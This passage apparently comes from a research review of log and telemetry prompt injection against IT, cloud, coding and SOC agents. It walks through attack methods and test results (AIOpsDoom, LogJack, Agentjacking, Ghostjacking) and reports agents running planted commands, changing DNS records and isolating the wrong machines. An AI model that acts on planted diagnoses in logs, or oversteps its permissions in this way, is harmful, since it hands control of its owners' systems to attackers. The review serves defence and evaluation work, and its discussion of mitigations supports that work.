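The most detailed evidence on weakened defences comes from IT operations. AIOpsDoom, the tool that Pasquini and colleagues built to plant text in error records, attacks repair agents from outside, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model or agent the target uses. The attack has five stages:

1. The attacker explores the public site, identifies its software, and chooses a harmful change that could pass for a repair.
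2. The attacker writes a short text that blames the site's errors on a plausible cause and offers the harmful change as the solution.
3. AIOpsDoom sends malformed requests, so that the site's error records contain the text.
4. The errors trigger an alert, which starts the agent. If the agent runs on a schedule instead, the attacker waits.
5. The agent finds the text and proposes or makes the change, and the attacker exploits the result.

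In one run on a test social network, the agent took network and memory measurements in its first four steps. In the fifth, it fetched the web server's log, which contained the planted text. It then attributed the errors to an outdated server and upgraded the server from a software source the attacker had named. In a real attack, that source could have supplied any program the attacker chose.

Pasquini and colleagues call this method adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking normally means that an AI system finds a shortcut that meets its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose. Here the attacker supplies the shortcut. The name is a little misleading, because the agent accepts a wrong answer that looks complete rather than exploiting a flaw in how anyone scores its work.

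A model may treat an order to disregard the investigation and install a program as suspicious because the order conflicts with the agent's task. A false explanation leaves that task unchanged.

Pasquini and colleagues also kept the harmful repair but replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt injections. They used the combination of agent, model and application that had been easiest to attack. None of the injections worked. In 54% of runs the agent identified an attack and suggested countermeasures, and in another 43% it ignored the injected text.

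The ten injections were stock phrases from public sources, and several were written to make chatbots play a role. A better-written order might have succeeded sometimes. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that attackers benefit from fitting their text to the agent's task than that orders in general are harmless.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs five times. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. The table breaks this rate down by application, agent design, model and repair.

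| What varied | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Application | Social network | 97% |
| | Online shop | 92% |
| | Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash, which adds supervision of each step | 89% |
| Harmful repair | Downgrade to a vulnerable version | 93% |
| | Add an untrusted software source | 88% |
| | Weaken a security setting | 88% |

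The hotel application was harder to attack because outsiders could write only to records of requested web addresses, where encoding replaced spaces and punctuation and garbled the text. The paper's figures for this application don't quite agree, since elsewhere it reports 13 failures in 60 trials, which would give a success rate of 78%. The attack on the online shop needed little planted text. It succeeded 92% of the time, although AIOpsDoom produced only about one planted record for every 18 requests.

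The newer GPT-4.1 did better than GPT-4o, but it still failed 82% of the time, even with the more careful Flash design. Both models are now old. In a smaller test, where the agent received no alert and had to look for problems itself, the attack worked in 11 of 15 trials with GPT-4.1 and the Flash design.

The 90% figure measures how often agents chose the harmful repair, not how often an attacker would take over a system. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the repair, even if a person would still have had to carry it out. Another LLM judged whether the agent's answer matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

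The test applications also had no real faults, and all the errors came from the attacker's requests. During a real outage, an agent might find better evidence for the true cause than for the attacker's false one.

Pasquini and colleagues ran three existing detectors on every line the agent received, and they gave almost no protection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the planted text, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three flagged clean text. They probably failed because the planted text reads like a technical diagnosis. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes all user-written text, so it doesn't have to judge which text was planted.

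### Planted commands in cloud logs

Shah tested a wider range of models in April 2026, using agents that debug cloud services. The LogJack benchmark contains 32 attack texts in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Each text includes a command that would, for example, give an account more rights, copy data out or run the attacker's program. Some texts are obvious attempts to override the model. Others cite an invented procedure number to look like normal operations, or split the command across several lines.

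Eight models read each text five times, for 160 trials per model. Their instructions allowed them to run commands to investigate and fix problems. Shah's software intercepted every command before it ran, so the results show what the models tried to do. The main measure was whether a model's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

Shah also gave the models ten harmless records as controls. Some were reports of incidents that staff had already resolved, including the commands they had used.

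| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless records | Recognised the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 9% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21% |
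| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 72% |

Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of control trials, which contained no attack, so part of its problem is a general tendency to carry out whatever a log describes. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands slightly more often after harmless records than after attacks, so the attacks didn't make it more dangerous overall, although it copied the attacker's command exactly in 8.8% of trials.

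Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. It never issued a planted command, and it issued no dangerous commands after harmless records. In 19.4% of trials with attack texts, however, it issued other commands that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Some of these may have been reasonable responses to an apparent attack. The software matches patterns, such as any change to access rights, a method Shah describes as brittle.

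A model could also identify an attack without resisting it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a command as suspicious, removed the outside address it would have sent data to, and issued the rest. The remaining command would have changed a setting in a live system if Shah's software had let it through. GPT-4o resisted one obvious override in all five trials, but when a planted command cited an invented procedure, it issued the command all five times. Devstral's justification for one command was that the log documented it as the resolution.

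Six of the texts would have let the attacker run their own program, usually the most serious outcome because the program can do anything the agent's account can. All of the eight models except the two Claude models issued at least one of those commands. Shah's planted commands also include attempts to copy data out, but LogJack reports no separate success rate for them, so it adds little to what is known about disclosure.

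When Shah added an instruction to report findings and not execute any fixes, the rate at which models issued planted commands fell to 1.9% for Gemini and to 0.6% or less for every other model except Llama, which still issued them in 30% of trials. The instruction also eliminated dangerous commands after harmless records. It's a simple precaution for an agent whose job is only to investigate, but it doesn't help an agent that is supposed to make repairs, and some models, such as Llama, don't follow it reliably. Removing the tools that make changes would be safer, because it would work even if the model didn't follow its instructions.

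The commercial guardrail classifiers did as badly as they had against AIOpsDoom. Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught 1 of the 32 attack texts and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI also caught one, and wrongly flagged a harmless record. The logs reached the model as tool-call results, which Amazon's guardrail did not inspect. According to Shah, the guardrails detected the same texts without the surrounding log formatting. A security team that tests a guardrail with only the attack text could therefore get a much better result than it would with real logs.

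### Containment of the wrong target

Neither experiment measured disruptive containment, which matters more for a SOC. Barnes (2026) tested this in *OpenSec* with a simulated security incident in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen login, moves to other computers and tries to steal data. The defending agent has 15 steps in which it can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains and reset accounts. Barnes scored the agent's actions and ignored its written claims about them.

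Four models each completed 40 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes in which each model took any containment action, the share in which it took at least one wrong action, and the average step at which it first acted.

| Model | Any containment | Wrong containment | First containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | Step 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | Step 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | Step 8.6 |
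| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | Step 10.6 |

When the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they often contained something harmless as well. Only 38% to 54% of their containment actions came after they had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target. They still took more than twice as many correct actions as wrong ones, so a typical bad episode was a useful response with some collateral damage. In a company, that might be an outage on a server unrelated to the attack.

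Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears the most careful mainly because it acted less often. It contained something in 25 episodes and made a wrong choice in 18 of them (72%), compared with 70% for DeepSeek. It took no containment action in another 15 episodes, although each simulated a real attack. Barnes's scoring doesn't penalise inaction, so it can't show whether waiting avoided more harm than it caused.

Barnes's results don't show that the attacker's text caused these wrong actions, because every scenario contained prompt injections and Barnes didn't run a version without them for comparison. The models may overuse containment even without an injection. Their instructions listed every containment tool with examples of how to use it, which may have made them more likely to act.

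Barnes used a separate measure that comes closer to isolating the attacker's influence, counting a violation when an agent used a detail in a tool call, such as a domain name, that had appeared only in injected text. Injections that fitted the context of the incident caused violations at a rate of 15% to 25%, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 7% for obvious overrides and 0% to 10% for more complex or multilingual injections. As Pasquini and colleagues and Shah also report, text resembling ordinary work was more effective. But searching the logs for a planted domain name would count as a violation under Barnes's definition, so some of these cases may have done no harm.

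The number of scenarios is also unclear. Barnes describes 60 test scenarios, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, but reports results for 40 at the "standard" level. Each model may have run the 20 standard scenarios twice, in which case the results cover half as many different incidents as they appear to. Even with 40 separate scenarios, a difference of a few percentage points between models would mean little.

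### Has anyone demonstrated this on a working SOC system?

OpenSec is a simulator, and LogJack stopped every command before it ran. However, a preprint by Nguyen reports an attack on a deployed detection and response system in which an LLM reads logs and changes firewall rules without approval. Nguyen calls the attack actuator hijacking, because an actuator is the part of a system that carries out an action. The attacker has no access to the SOC and only has to generate logged activity on a computer the SOC monitors.

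Nguyen tested eight scenarios, and the attack caused a harmful action in three. In one, the system blocked its own network gateway, which connects the network to the outside. When Nguyen added a defence that accepts only values from trusted fields as inputs to an action, none of the eight attacks succeeded. With so few scenarios, three successes are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. Nguyen presents the work as a case study of one model and one deployment, and it should probably count only as evidence that such an attack is possible.

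According to the preprint, earlier research on prompt injection against SOCs demonstrated only misleading output. This is true of some well-known work. The copilot that Pandey and Bhujang tested had no tools. LevelBlue's demonstrations only altered summaries, although its researcher noted that a real attacker would then abuse an agent's tools.

The claim is too broad as a description of the whole field. Barnes measured containment actions in a SOC simulation that contained injections. Seymour, who tested agents built on a production SIEM, lists attacker-directed tool calls among the possible effects. Pasquini and colleagues, Shah, and Tenet also studied harmful actions, but outside the SOC. Tenet's Ghostjacking demonstrations targeted coding assistants.

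The general idea is older than LLM agents. Pasquini and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Molina-Markham and others, which showed that false telemetry could mislead network defence systems trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The attacker in that paper already had extensive access to the target. Nguyen's work may be new in combining an outside attacker, an LLM and a real system that acts on its own.

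### How far do results from IT and cloud agents apply to a SOC?

Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to transfer readily to SOC agents, possibly with worse consequences, because SOC agents read similar telemetry to the agents they attacked and investigate it in similar ways. They leave testing this to future research. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* treats the attack as a direct threat to SOC agents, and notes that Microsoft's research on guided response doesn't report how well its system withstands attacker-written telemetry.

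Attackers could probably reach a SOC agent by the same route, because a web server records the same error whether an IT agent or a SOC agent reads it. The success rates probably transfer less well, partly because the tools differ. The agents in both experiments could run almost any command, and Shah describes LogJack's results as an upper bound for agents with narrower tools. Microsoft's triage agent can classify and resolve alerts, so it could not act on text suggesting a software downgrade. A general-purpose model that a SOC has connected to a command line through MCP would be much closer to the agents Shah tested.

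A SOC agent should also be more suspicious than an IT agent. An IT agent usually treats errors as faults, while a SOC agent's job is to consider whether someone caused them on purpose. In Canale's simulation of SOC triage, a first cover story got the models to close only about a fifth of the attack alerts they would otherwise have kept open, far below the 90% success rate that Pasquini and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, because Canale used newer models, warned them about untrusted fields, and counted wrongly closed alerts instead of harmful repairs. Still, assuming a 90% success rate against a SOC agent would probably be too pessimistic.

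Another difference is that LLM copilots generally work with an analyst in the loop, according to *AgentSOC* (2026), which proposes a more autonomous system. The analyst might reject a strange request that an autonomous agent would carry out. But none of these experiments measured how often people approve a harmful action, and Pasquini and colleagues designed their harmful actions to look like common repairs. Agents also tended to add accurate details to a false diagnosis, which would make the request harder to reject.

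Disruptive containment may be easier to cause in a SOC than these results suggest. To weaken defences, an attacker has to get the agent to do something unusual, such as installing old software. But isolating computers and blocking addresses are part of a SOC agent's normal work. The attacker can give the agent a reason to do either by carrying out a real attack, and then only has to mislead it about the target. In LevelBlue's decoy demonstration, for example, an agent with permission to isolate computers could have disconnected the payroll workstation while an intruder carried on elsewhere.

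## Has this been done to real products, or by real attackers?

Most of the attacks described so far took place in simulators, on test applications or on logs that researchers had written. Outside those settings, researchers have published several demonstrations and attackers have started writing text for AI security tools, but none of the cases below is confirmed harm through a SOC copilot. This section uses three grades of evidence. In a demonstration, researchers mislead a product that companies use, normally on their own accounts. Malicious text in the wild is text that an actual attacker wrote for an AI system to read, whether or not it had any effect. Harm is confirmed only if there is a victim and evidence that a misled AI system contributed to the damage.

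### Agentjacking: a false error report that runs code

Tenet Security, the company behind the Sentry demonstration described earlier, is an Israeli startup that sells protection against misbehaving AI agents. It published its first attack of this kind, which it named Agentjacking, in *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* on 9 June 2026.

The attacker copies a website's public Sentry key and uses it to send Sentry a false error report. The report contains a command in a section that looks like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command on the developer's computer, with the developer's permissions. The attacker's program can then copy cloud keys, code-hosting passwords and the addresses of private code.

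Tenet tried this on Cursor, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and it worked 85% of the time in controlled tests, according to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*. The agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys would let an outsider submit a false report, though some of these organisations may have no agent that reads such reports.

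The attack seems to have reached agents outside Tenet's own laboratory, though accounts differ. Tenet writes that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors in controlled testing, and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) reports assistants at more than 100 companies, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* refers to over 100 real-world targets. One company can run many agents, so more than 100 agents does not necessarily mean more than 100 companies.

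If even some of those agents belonged to outside companies, this is stronger evidence than a test on a researcher's laptop, because the agents presumably had the settings and permissions their owners gave them. It is still a demonstration, since the code came from Tenet, which says it breached nothing.

### Ghostjacking: an attack that starts with a blocked request

On 9 August, at DEF CON 34, Tenet presented a follow-up called Ghostjacking, which used data from Cloudflare and Datadog as well as Sentry. The Cloudflare version is the closest to SOC work because it starts when an analyst asks an agent to review requests the firewall blocked.

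The attacker sends a request that the firewall is sure to block. The request's User-Agent field contains text that imitates a security scanner's report of a fault in the company's DNS settings. When the agent reads the firewall log, it treats the fault as genuine and changes the DNS records to fix it. This can redirect the company's website visitors and incoming email to the attacker's domain. SecurityWeek adds that the agent reports the issue as resolved, so the analyst has no obvious reason to look again.

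The attack depends on the agent being able to both read records and change settings. In the version SC Media describes, a Cursor agent could read Cloudflare's records through one MCP connection and change Cloudflare's settings through another. With only the first connection, the agent could have repeated the false finding to the analyst but could not have changed any DNS record.

Tenet reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Press accounts of the talk do not give the number of attempts. If there were only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%.

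Even the low end would be surprising, because Sonnet 4.6 never issued a planted command in Shah's 160 LogJack trials. Shah used a fixed set of 32 texts, while Tenet could tailor its text to one agent and one task. Tenet also had an AI agent develop an attack against another session of the same AI, and told SecurityWeek that each refusal revealed wording the target would accept. It is unclear whether Tenet developed the Cloudflare text this way. Different software around the model may also explain part of the gap. But a model's good score on fixed attack texts is probably a poor predictor of how it would do against an attacker who can practise on the same model.

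In the Datadog version, Tenet used an exposed key to plant a false urgent alert. An engineer who asked Claude Code to check for errors would set off a command that copied passwords and cloud credentials to the attacker.

In the Sentry version, Sentry's own agent, Seer, passed on the false repair as its own finding, and a coding agent then ran the attacker's program. A rule telling the coding agent to distrust raw error reports might not have helped, because it received another agent's analysis.

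### How many companies does Ghostjacking affect?

Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The figure seems to be based on product use, since the article reports that 42% of them use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. A company that uses Cloudflare is at risk from this attack only if it has also given an agent access to the firewall log and permission to change DNS settings.

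Tenet's narrower count is more useful. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare MCP setup, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies (about 1% of the list). The real number is probably higher, because an outsider can't see every company's agents, but the published figures don't support "half".

Tenet has a commercial interest in these results. It argues that the real remedy is to watch agents while they run and stop harmful actions, which is close to what it sells. The press accounts rely on Tenet's description and mention no independent replication. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* states that all the reported Ghostjacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests.

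The agents were also mostly coding assistants, so the results apply more directly to a SOC that has connected a general-purpose model to its firewall through MCP than to a triage agent with a few fixed functions. Tenet says the same pattern appears when companies connect Splunk, a widely used SIEM, to a system that builds software, but the press accounts don't describe a demonstration.

### Phishing links in Google's log summaries

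Gemini Cloud Assist, which Google built to explain cloud systems, can summarise log entries for Google Cloud customers. In December 2024, the security company Tenable told Google that text in a log could alter those summaries. Tenable published the details in *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025).

Tenable set up a mock victim with a small program running on Google Cloud and sent the program a web request with text planted in the User-Agent field. The text imitated the end of that field so that Cloud Assist's model would treat the rest of the text as separate from the log entry. Google Cloud logged the request as usual. When the researchers, playing the victim, asked Cloud Assist to explain the entry, its summary included a phishing link they had supplied.

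The planted text was hard to see because Cloud Assist shortened the log details on screen, and a user had to open "Additional prompt details" to read the full entry. The victim also didn't have to choose the poisoned entry. A general question, such as which program had run most recently, could lead Cloud Assist to fetch it.

Tenable's later post, *The Trifecta*, describes a more serious possibility. Cloud Assist could query an inventory of the customer's cloud resources, so an attacker might plant text instructing it to look for badly configured permissions and put the results into a link. Anyone who clicked the link would send that information to the attacker. Tenable wrote that this should be possible but did not report doing it. The post does report successful thefts of personal data from Gemini, but these used a user's search history and a browsing tool, not cloud logs.

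Google confirmed the finding on 2 January 2025, paid Tenable a bounty in February and reported a fix on 5 March, eleven weeks after Tenable's first message. Tenable rated the risk medium, which seems fair because the demonstrated attack needed someone to click a link and enter a password.

### Did Grafana's assistant leak data silently?

Many companies use Grafana to view logs and measurements on shared dashboards. In April 2026, Noma Security disclosed GrafanaGhost, a flaw in Grafana's AI assistant. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, Noma combined an indirect prompt injection with ways around several of Grafana's protections.

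In the attack, planted text led the assistant to display an image from the attacker's server, with confidential data in the image's web address. When Grafana requested the image, the attacker's server received the data. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Grafana Labs, which makes the software, worked with Noma to confirm the problem and released a fix.

Published summaries disagree about how the text reached the assistant. According to Particle.news' *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Lets AI Features Leak Data From Grafana*, the attacker requested a specially written web address, which Grafana recorded in its logs. daily.dev reports that the text was in web pages the attacker controlled. Only the route through the logs would be telemetry injection.

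Noma and Grafana Labs also disagree about how serious the flaw was. Grafana Labs says the attack needed significant user involvement and that the assistant warned the user about the planted instructions. Noma says it took fewer than two steps and produced no visible warning. Grafana Labs patched GrafanaGhost, which is good evidence that the flaw was real, but without an independent test the evidence that an outsider could have stolen data unnoticed is weak. Noma told eSecurity Planet that it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw in the wild (*GrafanaGhost Flaw Allows Silent Data Exfiltration*).

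### What the makers fixed

The makers' responses were much narrower than the problem.

| Product | What the planted text achieved | What the maker changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Cloud Assist | Put a phishing link in a log summary | Stopped making links clickable in log summaries |
| Grafana's assistant | Sent data out in the address of an image | Corrected the component that displays images |
| Sentry, with coding agents | Ran the attacker's program | Added a filter for one specific piece of text |
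| Cloudflare and Datadog, with coding agents | Redirected a domain; copied credentials | No specific change named in press accounts |

Google and Grafana Labs each closed a route that the attacker had used to send the user a link or get data out of the company. These fixes are worthwhile and work whatever the model writes, but they don't prevent text in a log from changing the rest of a summary. After Google's change, the attacker's web address can still appear as plain text. An attacker also needs no link or image to make a summary name the wrong source address, as happened in LevelBlue's demonstrations.

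Sentry declined to address the underlying cause and, The Next Web reports, called the problem "technically not defensible". Its argument is reasonable, because its service exists to accept error reports from strangers' browsers, and a false report can look exactly like a real one. Tenet told SC Media that everything fixable in the three Ghostjacking routes had been fixed before its talk, but that the platforms acknowledged they could not close the gap at their end. The platforms may describe their position differently.

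Tenet also found an ordinary software bug in Claude Desktop. A malicious document could get data out of the application's sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, because a network check accepted an access token from the attacker's own account. Anthropic fixed the check before the talk, but none of the companies could release a similar patch to make a model reliably disregard instructions in a log entry.

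### Text that attackers wrote for AI tools

Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 8 September 2026 describes the clearest example from a criminal group. The group, which Google calls UNC6780, plants malware in open-source software that other programmers download and use. Many companies scan such software before using it, and some scanners use an LLM to read the code.

According to SecurityBrief, UNC6780 put text for these scanners in the comments of its JavaScript loaders, small programs that fetch and start the main malware. A computer ignores comments when it runs a program, so the group could write anything there without affecting the malware. The text was meant to make an LLM scanner fail or skip its analysis of the surrounding code. Seymour's "denial of analysis" is the same idea applied to SOC agents.

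Whether this helps an attacker depends partly on what the company does when a scan fails. The attacker gains nothing if the company's software blocks any package that the scanner could not finish reading, but the comment has worked if the software lets the package through or records the failure as "no threat found".

The reporting shows what UNC6780 was trying to do, but not that the attempt made any scanner fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) quotes Google as expecting the "apparent success" of the group's malware to encourage imitators. That phrase refers to the malware as a whole, which has other ways of spreading and avoiding detection. For example, it hides files in AI coding assistants' folders and uses altered configuration files to get those assistants to run its scripts. The group also steals credentials for AI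 tools and sells them to other criminals.

The UNC6780 case therefore involved malicious text in the wild, with no known effect. The malware sample Nakajima cites, which contains a passage addressed to AI analysis tools, is also evidence of an attempt. Both matter to a SOC because its copilot may receive suspicious files to examine. Neither shows an attacker using ordinary telemetry, such as a username or web request, to influence a SOC's verdict.

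One attempt to attack an AI triage system has a known outcome. On 27 February 2026, an attacker opened two issues (public bug reports) in the code repository for Datadog's monitoring software. Datadog used Claude to sort new issues automatically. sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarises Datadog's own account, describes the attacker as an autonomous AI agent.

The text instructed Claude to label every issue in the repository, add the attacker's account to the file that assigns code reviewers, and post a story to the company's Slack. Claude identified the issue as malicious and continued with the normal triage. The mix of a serious request for reviewer status and a playful one for a story suggests that whoever ran the agent may have been testing what was possible.

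This was a real attempt to mislead a working triage agent through text that anyone could submit, and it failed. But the agent sorted bug reports, not security alerts. Judging by Claude's reply, the text also seems to have been an open attempt to override its instructions, which was the least successful approach in most of the laboratory tests. The failure is weak evidence of how the same system would handle a false explanation that looked like an ordinary bug report.

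### Why a misled SOC copilot would be hard to notice

None of these sources documents an attacker misleading a SOC copilot during an intrusion. This may be because it hasn't happened often. Only about a third of SOCs have built AI into a defined workflow, and attackers usually can't tell which ones have. Overworked analysts also leave many alerts uninvestigated, so an intruder may have little need to mislead a copilot.

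However, a successful case would leave few signs. A wrongly closed alert looks like any other false alarm, and a harmful change comes from an account with permission to make it. Tenet calls an attack made up entirely of permitted steps an "Authorised Intent Chain".

The planted text usually stays in the logs, so an investigator could find it later, but only if they suspect the copilot before the SOC deletes the old logs. Intrusion reports normally focus on how the attacker got in and what they took. Once investigators have found a stolen password and a copied database, they may see no need to ask why an agent closed an alert three weeks earlier.

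Even an investigator who found both the planted text and the wrong verdict could not be sure that the text caused the verdict, because copilots also dismiss real attacks that contain no planted text. To show that it did, someone would have to run the same alert through the same model several times with the text and several times without it. That requires a copy of everything in the copilot's context window at the time, including its search results, and the same version of the model, which the maker may since have replaced.

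A SOC that established all this might not publish it. The customer would have to admit that its security tool helped an intruder, and the maker that its product failed at its main job. Research companies have an incentive to publish, because dramatic demonstrations attract customers. The public record therefore probably overstates how easy these attacks are in practice and understates how often real attempts have worked.

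Counting failed attempts would be more informative than waiting for a confirmed victim. Tenable points out that an attacker could send the same text to every public service on Google Cloud without choosing a target. If attackers are doing this on a large scale, companies that store logs for thousands of customers should be able to find it by searching for text addressed to an AI. This search would find crude instructions more easily than false explanations.

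## Can the text be filtered, marked or resisted before it misleads the model?

Google's and Grafana Labs' fixes only restricted what could leave their assistants, so planted text could still change the rest of an answer. Other defences try to stop the text from influencing the model at all. A copilot's maker can mark text from outsiders as untrusted, filter out the parts that look suspicious, replace all of it, or train the model to resist it.

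### Marking text as untrusted

Spotlighting alters untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. The simplest version puts markers around the text and tells the model not to follow instructions between them. Another inserts a special character between the words, so that even a fragment from the middle of a log entry looks different from the developer's instructions. A third encodes the text, which the model must decode before using. Microsoft combines spotlighting with stricter standing instructions and its Prompt Shields classifier, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

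Marking suits a SOC because it takes little effort and leaves the evidence intact, but it only works if the model acts on the marks. In the Watchtower experiment, tagging fields, a simple form of spotlighting, made false authority much less effective at changing verdicts but hardly protected summaries. A mark also doesn't show whether a claim in a log entry is true. A specific label, such as "typed by an anonymous visitor", should help the model judge that better than a general warning about untrusted data.

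Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that an attacker can also forge a source label by writing it into the text an agent reads. In one study they cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The study's researchers fixed this by matching each result to the tool call that had produced it. Ordinary software should therefore attach the label when a tool returns its data, and ignore any label inside the data.

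The label also has to be kept when the text is summarised. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests of agents that condense their memories, in which 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far to trust it. Software can avoid this by giving each summary the lowest trust level of any of its sources. In a SOC, however, almost every summary draws on at least one field an outsider wrote, so nearly all would get the lowest level. Labelling each claim separately would be more useful but harder to implement.

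### Filters and guardrail classifiers

A keyword filter removes or replaces phrases that commonly appear in prompt injections. It is fast and predictable, but an attacker can evade it by rewording the text. A guardrail classifier, a separate model trained on examples of injections and ordinary text, is more flexible. It scores each new passage by how closely it resembles an injection. Surrounding software can then block or delete a high-scoring passage, or warn the main model about it.

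The classifiers tested by Pasquini and colleagues and by Shah caught almost none of the text planted in telemetry, and results for coding agents are also poor. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a July 2026 benchmark in which Singh, Yang and Chen gave malicious issue reports to Codex Desktop, Cursor and Claude Code. Overall, 66.5% of the reports got past every guardrail, rising to 79.2% for Codex Desktop. None of the rejections came from the protections built into the agents' own software, so all of them must have come from the models themselves.

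False alarms could be a bigger problem in a SOC than in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues, which used clean text from applications in normal use. A SOC's logs are full of exploit code, phishing emails and odd command lines, so a classifier would have to distinguish text meant to exploit a server or deceive an employee from text meant to mislead a copilot.

Deleting flagged text creates another risk, because an attacker could add an obvious injection to a malicious request so that the filter removes the request before it reaches the copilot. A SOC would do better to keep the record, withhold the flagged words from the model, and treat the flag as a reason for an analyst to review the record.

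### How AIOpsShield replaces user text

AIOpsShield, the defence that Pasquini and colleagues built for IT operations agents, replaces everything in the telemetry that an outside user could have written. The first four steps below happen before deployment, and the fifth happens each time the agent requests data.

1. A crawler lists the parts of the application that accept input. The defender can add any that it missed.
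2. The tool that plants text in the AIOpsDoom attack sends malformed requests to each part, but with a harmless, unique string called a canary in place of the attacker's text.
3. AIOpsShield collects the application's logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the canary. Any field that contains it is one an outsider can write.
4. An LLM writes a template for each kind of affected record, separating the fixed wording from the parts that vary and naming each part. Software tests the template on sample records and sends it back for correction if it fails. For records already in a strict format, software derives the template without an LLM.
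5. When the agent requests telemetry, AIOpsShield matches the records against its templates and replaces each untrusted value with a placeholder.

In one example, a failed-login record contains a false explanation in both the username and the referrer. AIOpsShield replaces the username with "User#12" and the referrer with "Referrer_url#16". The agent still receives the time, the type of error and the part of the program that reported it. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can tell whether fifty errors came from one username or fifty different ones. People can still read the original records.

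When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded, compared with 90% before. The setup had produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the online shop and 12 for the hotel application.

That test favoured the defence, because AIOpsShield had found the vulnerable fields with the same crawler and request tool that the attack used. Another attacker might find a route that those tools missed. Pasquini and colleagues consider this unlikely after a thorough setup, because the defender can read the application's code and the attacker usually can't. They also acknowledge that LLM-written templates may fail on unexpected input, and recommend that a person check them.

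To test whether AIOpsShield interferes with ordinary work, researchers gave an agent 12 repair and diagnosis tasks without any attack, running each task three times with the defence and three times without it. The agent completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the agent failed every run of five tasks both with and without the defence, so those tasks could not have revealed any loss. The 12 tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrongly configured network port, and an agent can diagnose either without knowing what a visitor typed.

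### Would this work in a SOC?

AIOpsShield relies on the assumptions that the defender can list every kind of telemetry record in advance, that records have a regular structure, and that user text matters little to the diagnosis. All three hold less well in a SOC.

In the web-shop example, the copilot would see a placeholder instead of each search. It could still report a suspicious burst of requests, but it could not check what text had triggered the SQL rule. Some SQL rules match on an apostrophe, so a customer repeatedly searching for a book by O'Brien might look much like an attacker.

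The loss would be smaller for attacks that show up in counts and timing. In password spraying, for example, one address tries many usernames and fails once or twice with each. Consistent placeholders preserve that pattern, but they hide whether the attacker was guessing common names or working from a list of real employees.

In phishing emails and malicious command lines, most of the evidence is in the wording, and email text follows no template. A SOC also collects records from many products and adds new sources over time, so its staff could not easily list every affected field before deployment.

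As a compromise, ordinary software could examine each value before replacing it and give the copilot a few facts about the search words, such as which attack signature they matched, how long they were, and whether they contained an English sentence. An analyst who needed the words could open the original record. This should work for known attacks but would lose detail about new ones, where an LLM's flexibility is most useful. None of these studies measured how much accuracy a SOC agent would lose, so a SOC would have to measure the loss on its own alerts.

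### Training the model to resist

A copilot that has to read attacker-written text depends partly on the model's ability to resist it. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and text from tools has no authority to give instructions. During training, they give the model text that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction and reward it for ignoring that text and completing the original task.

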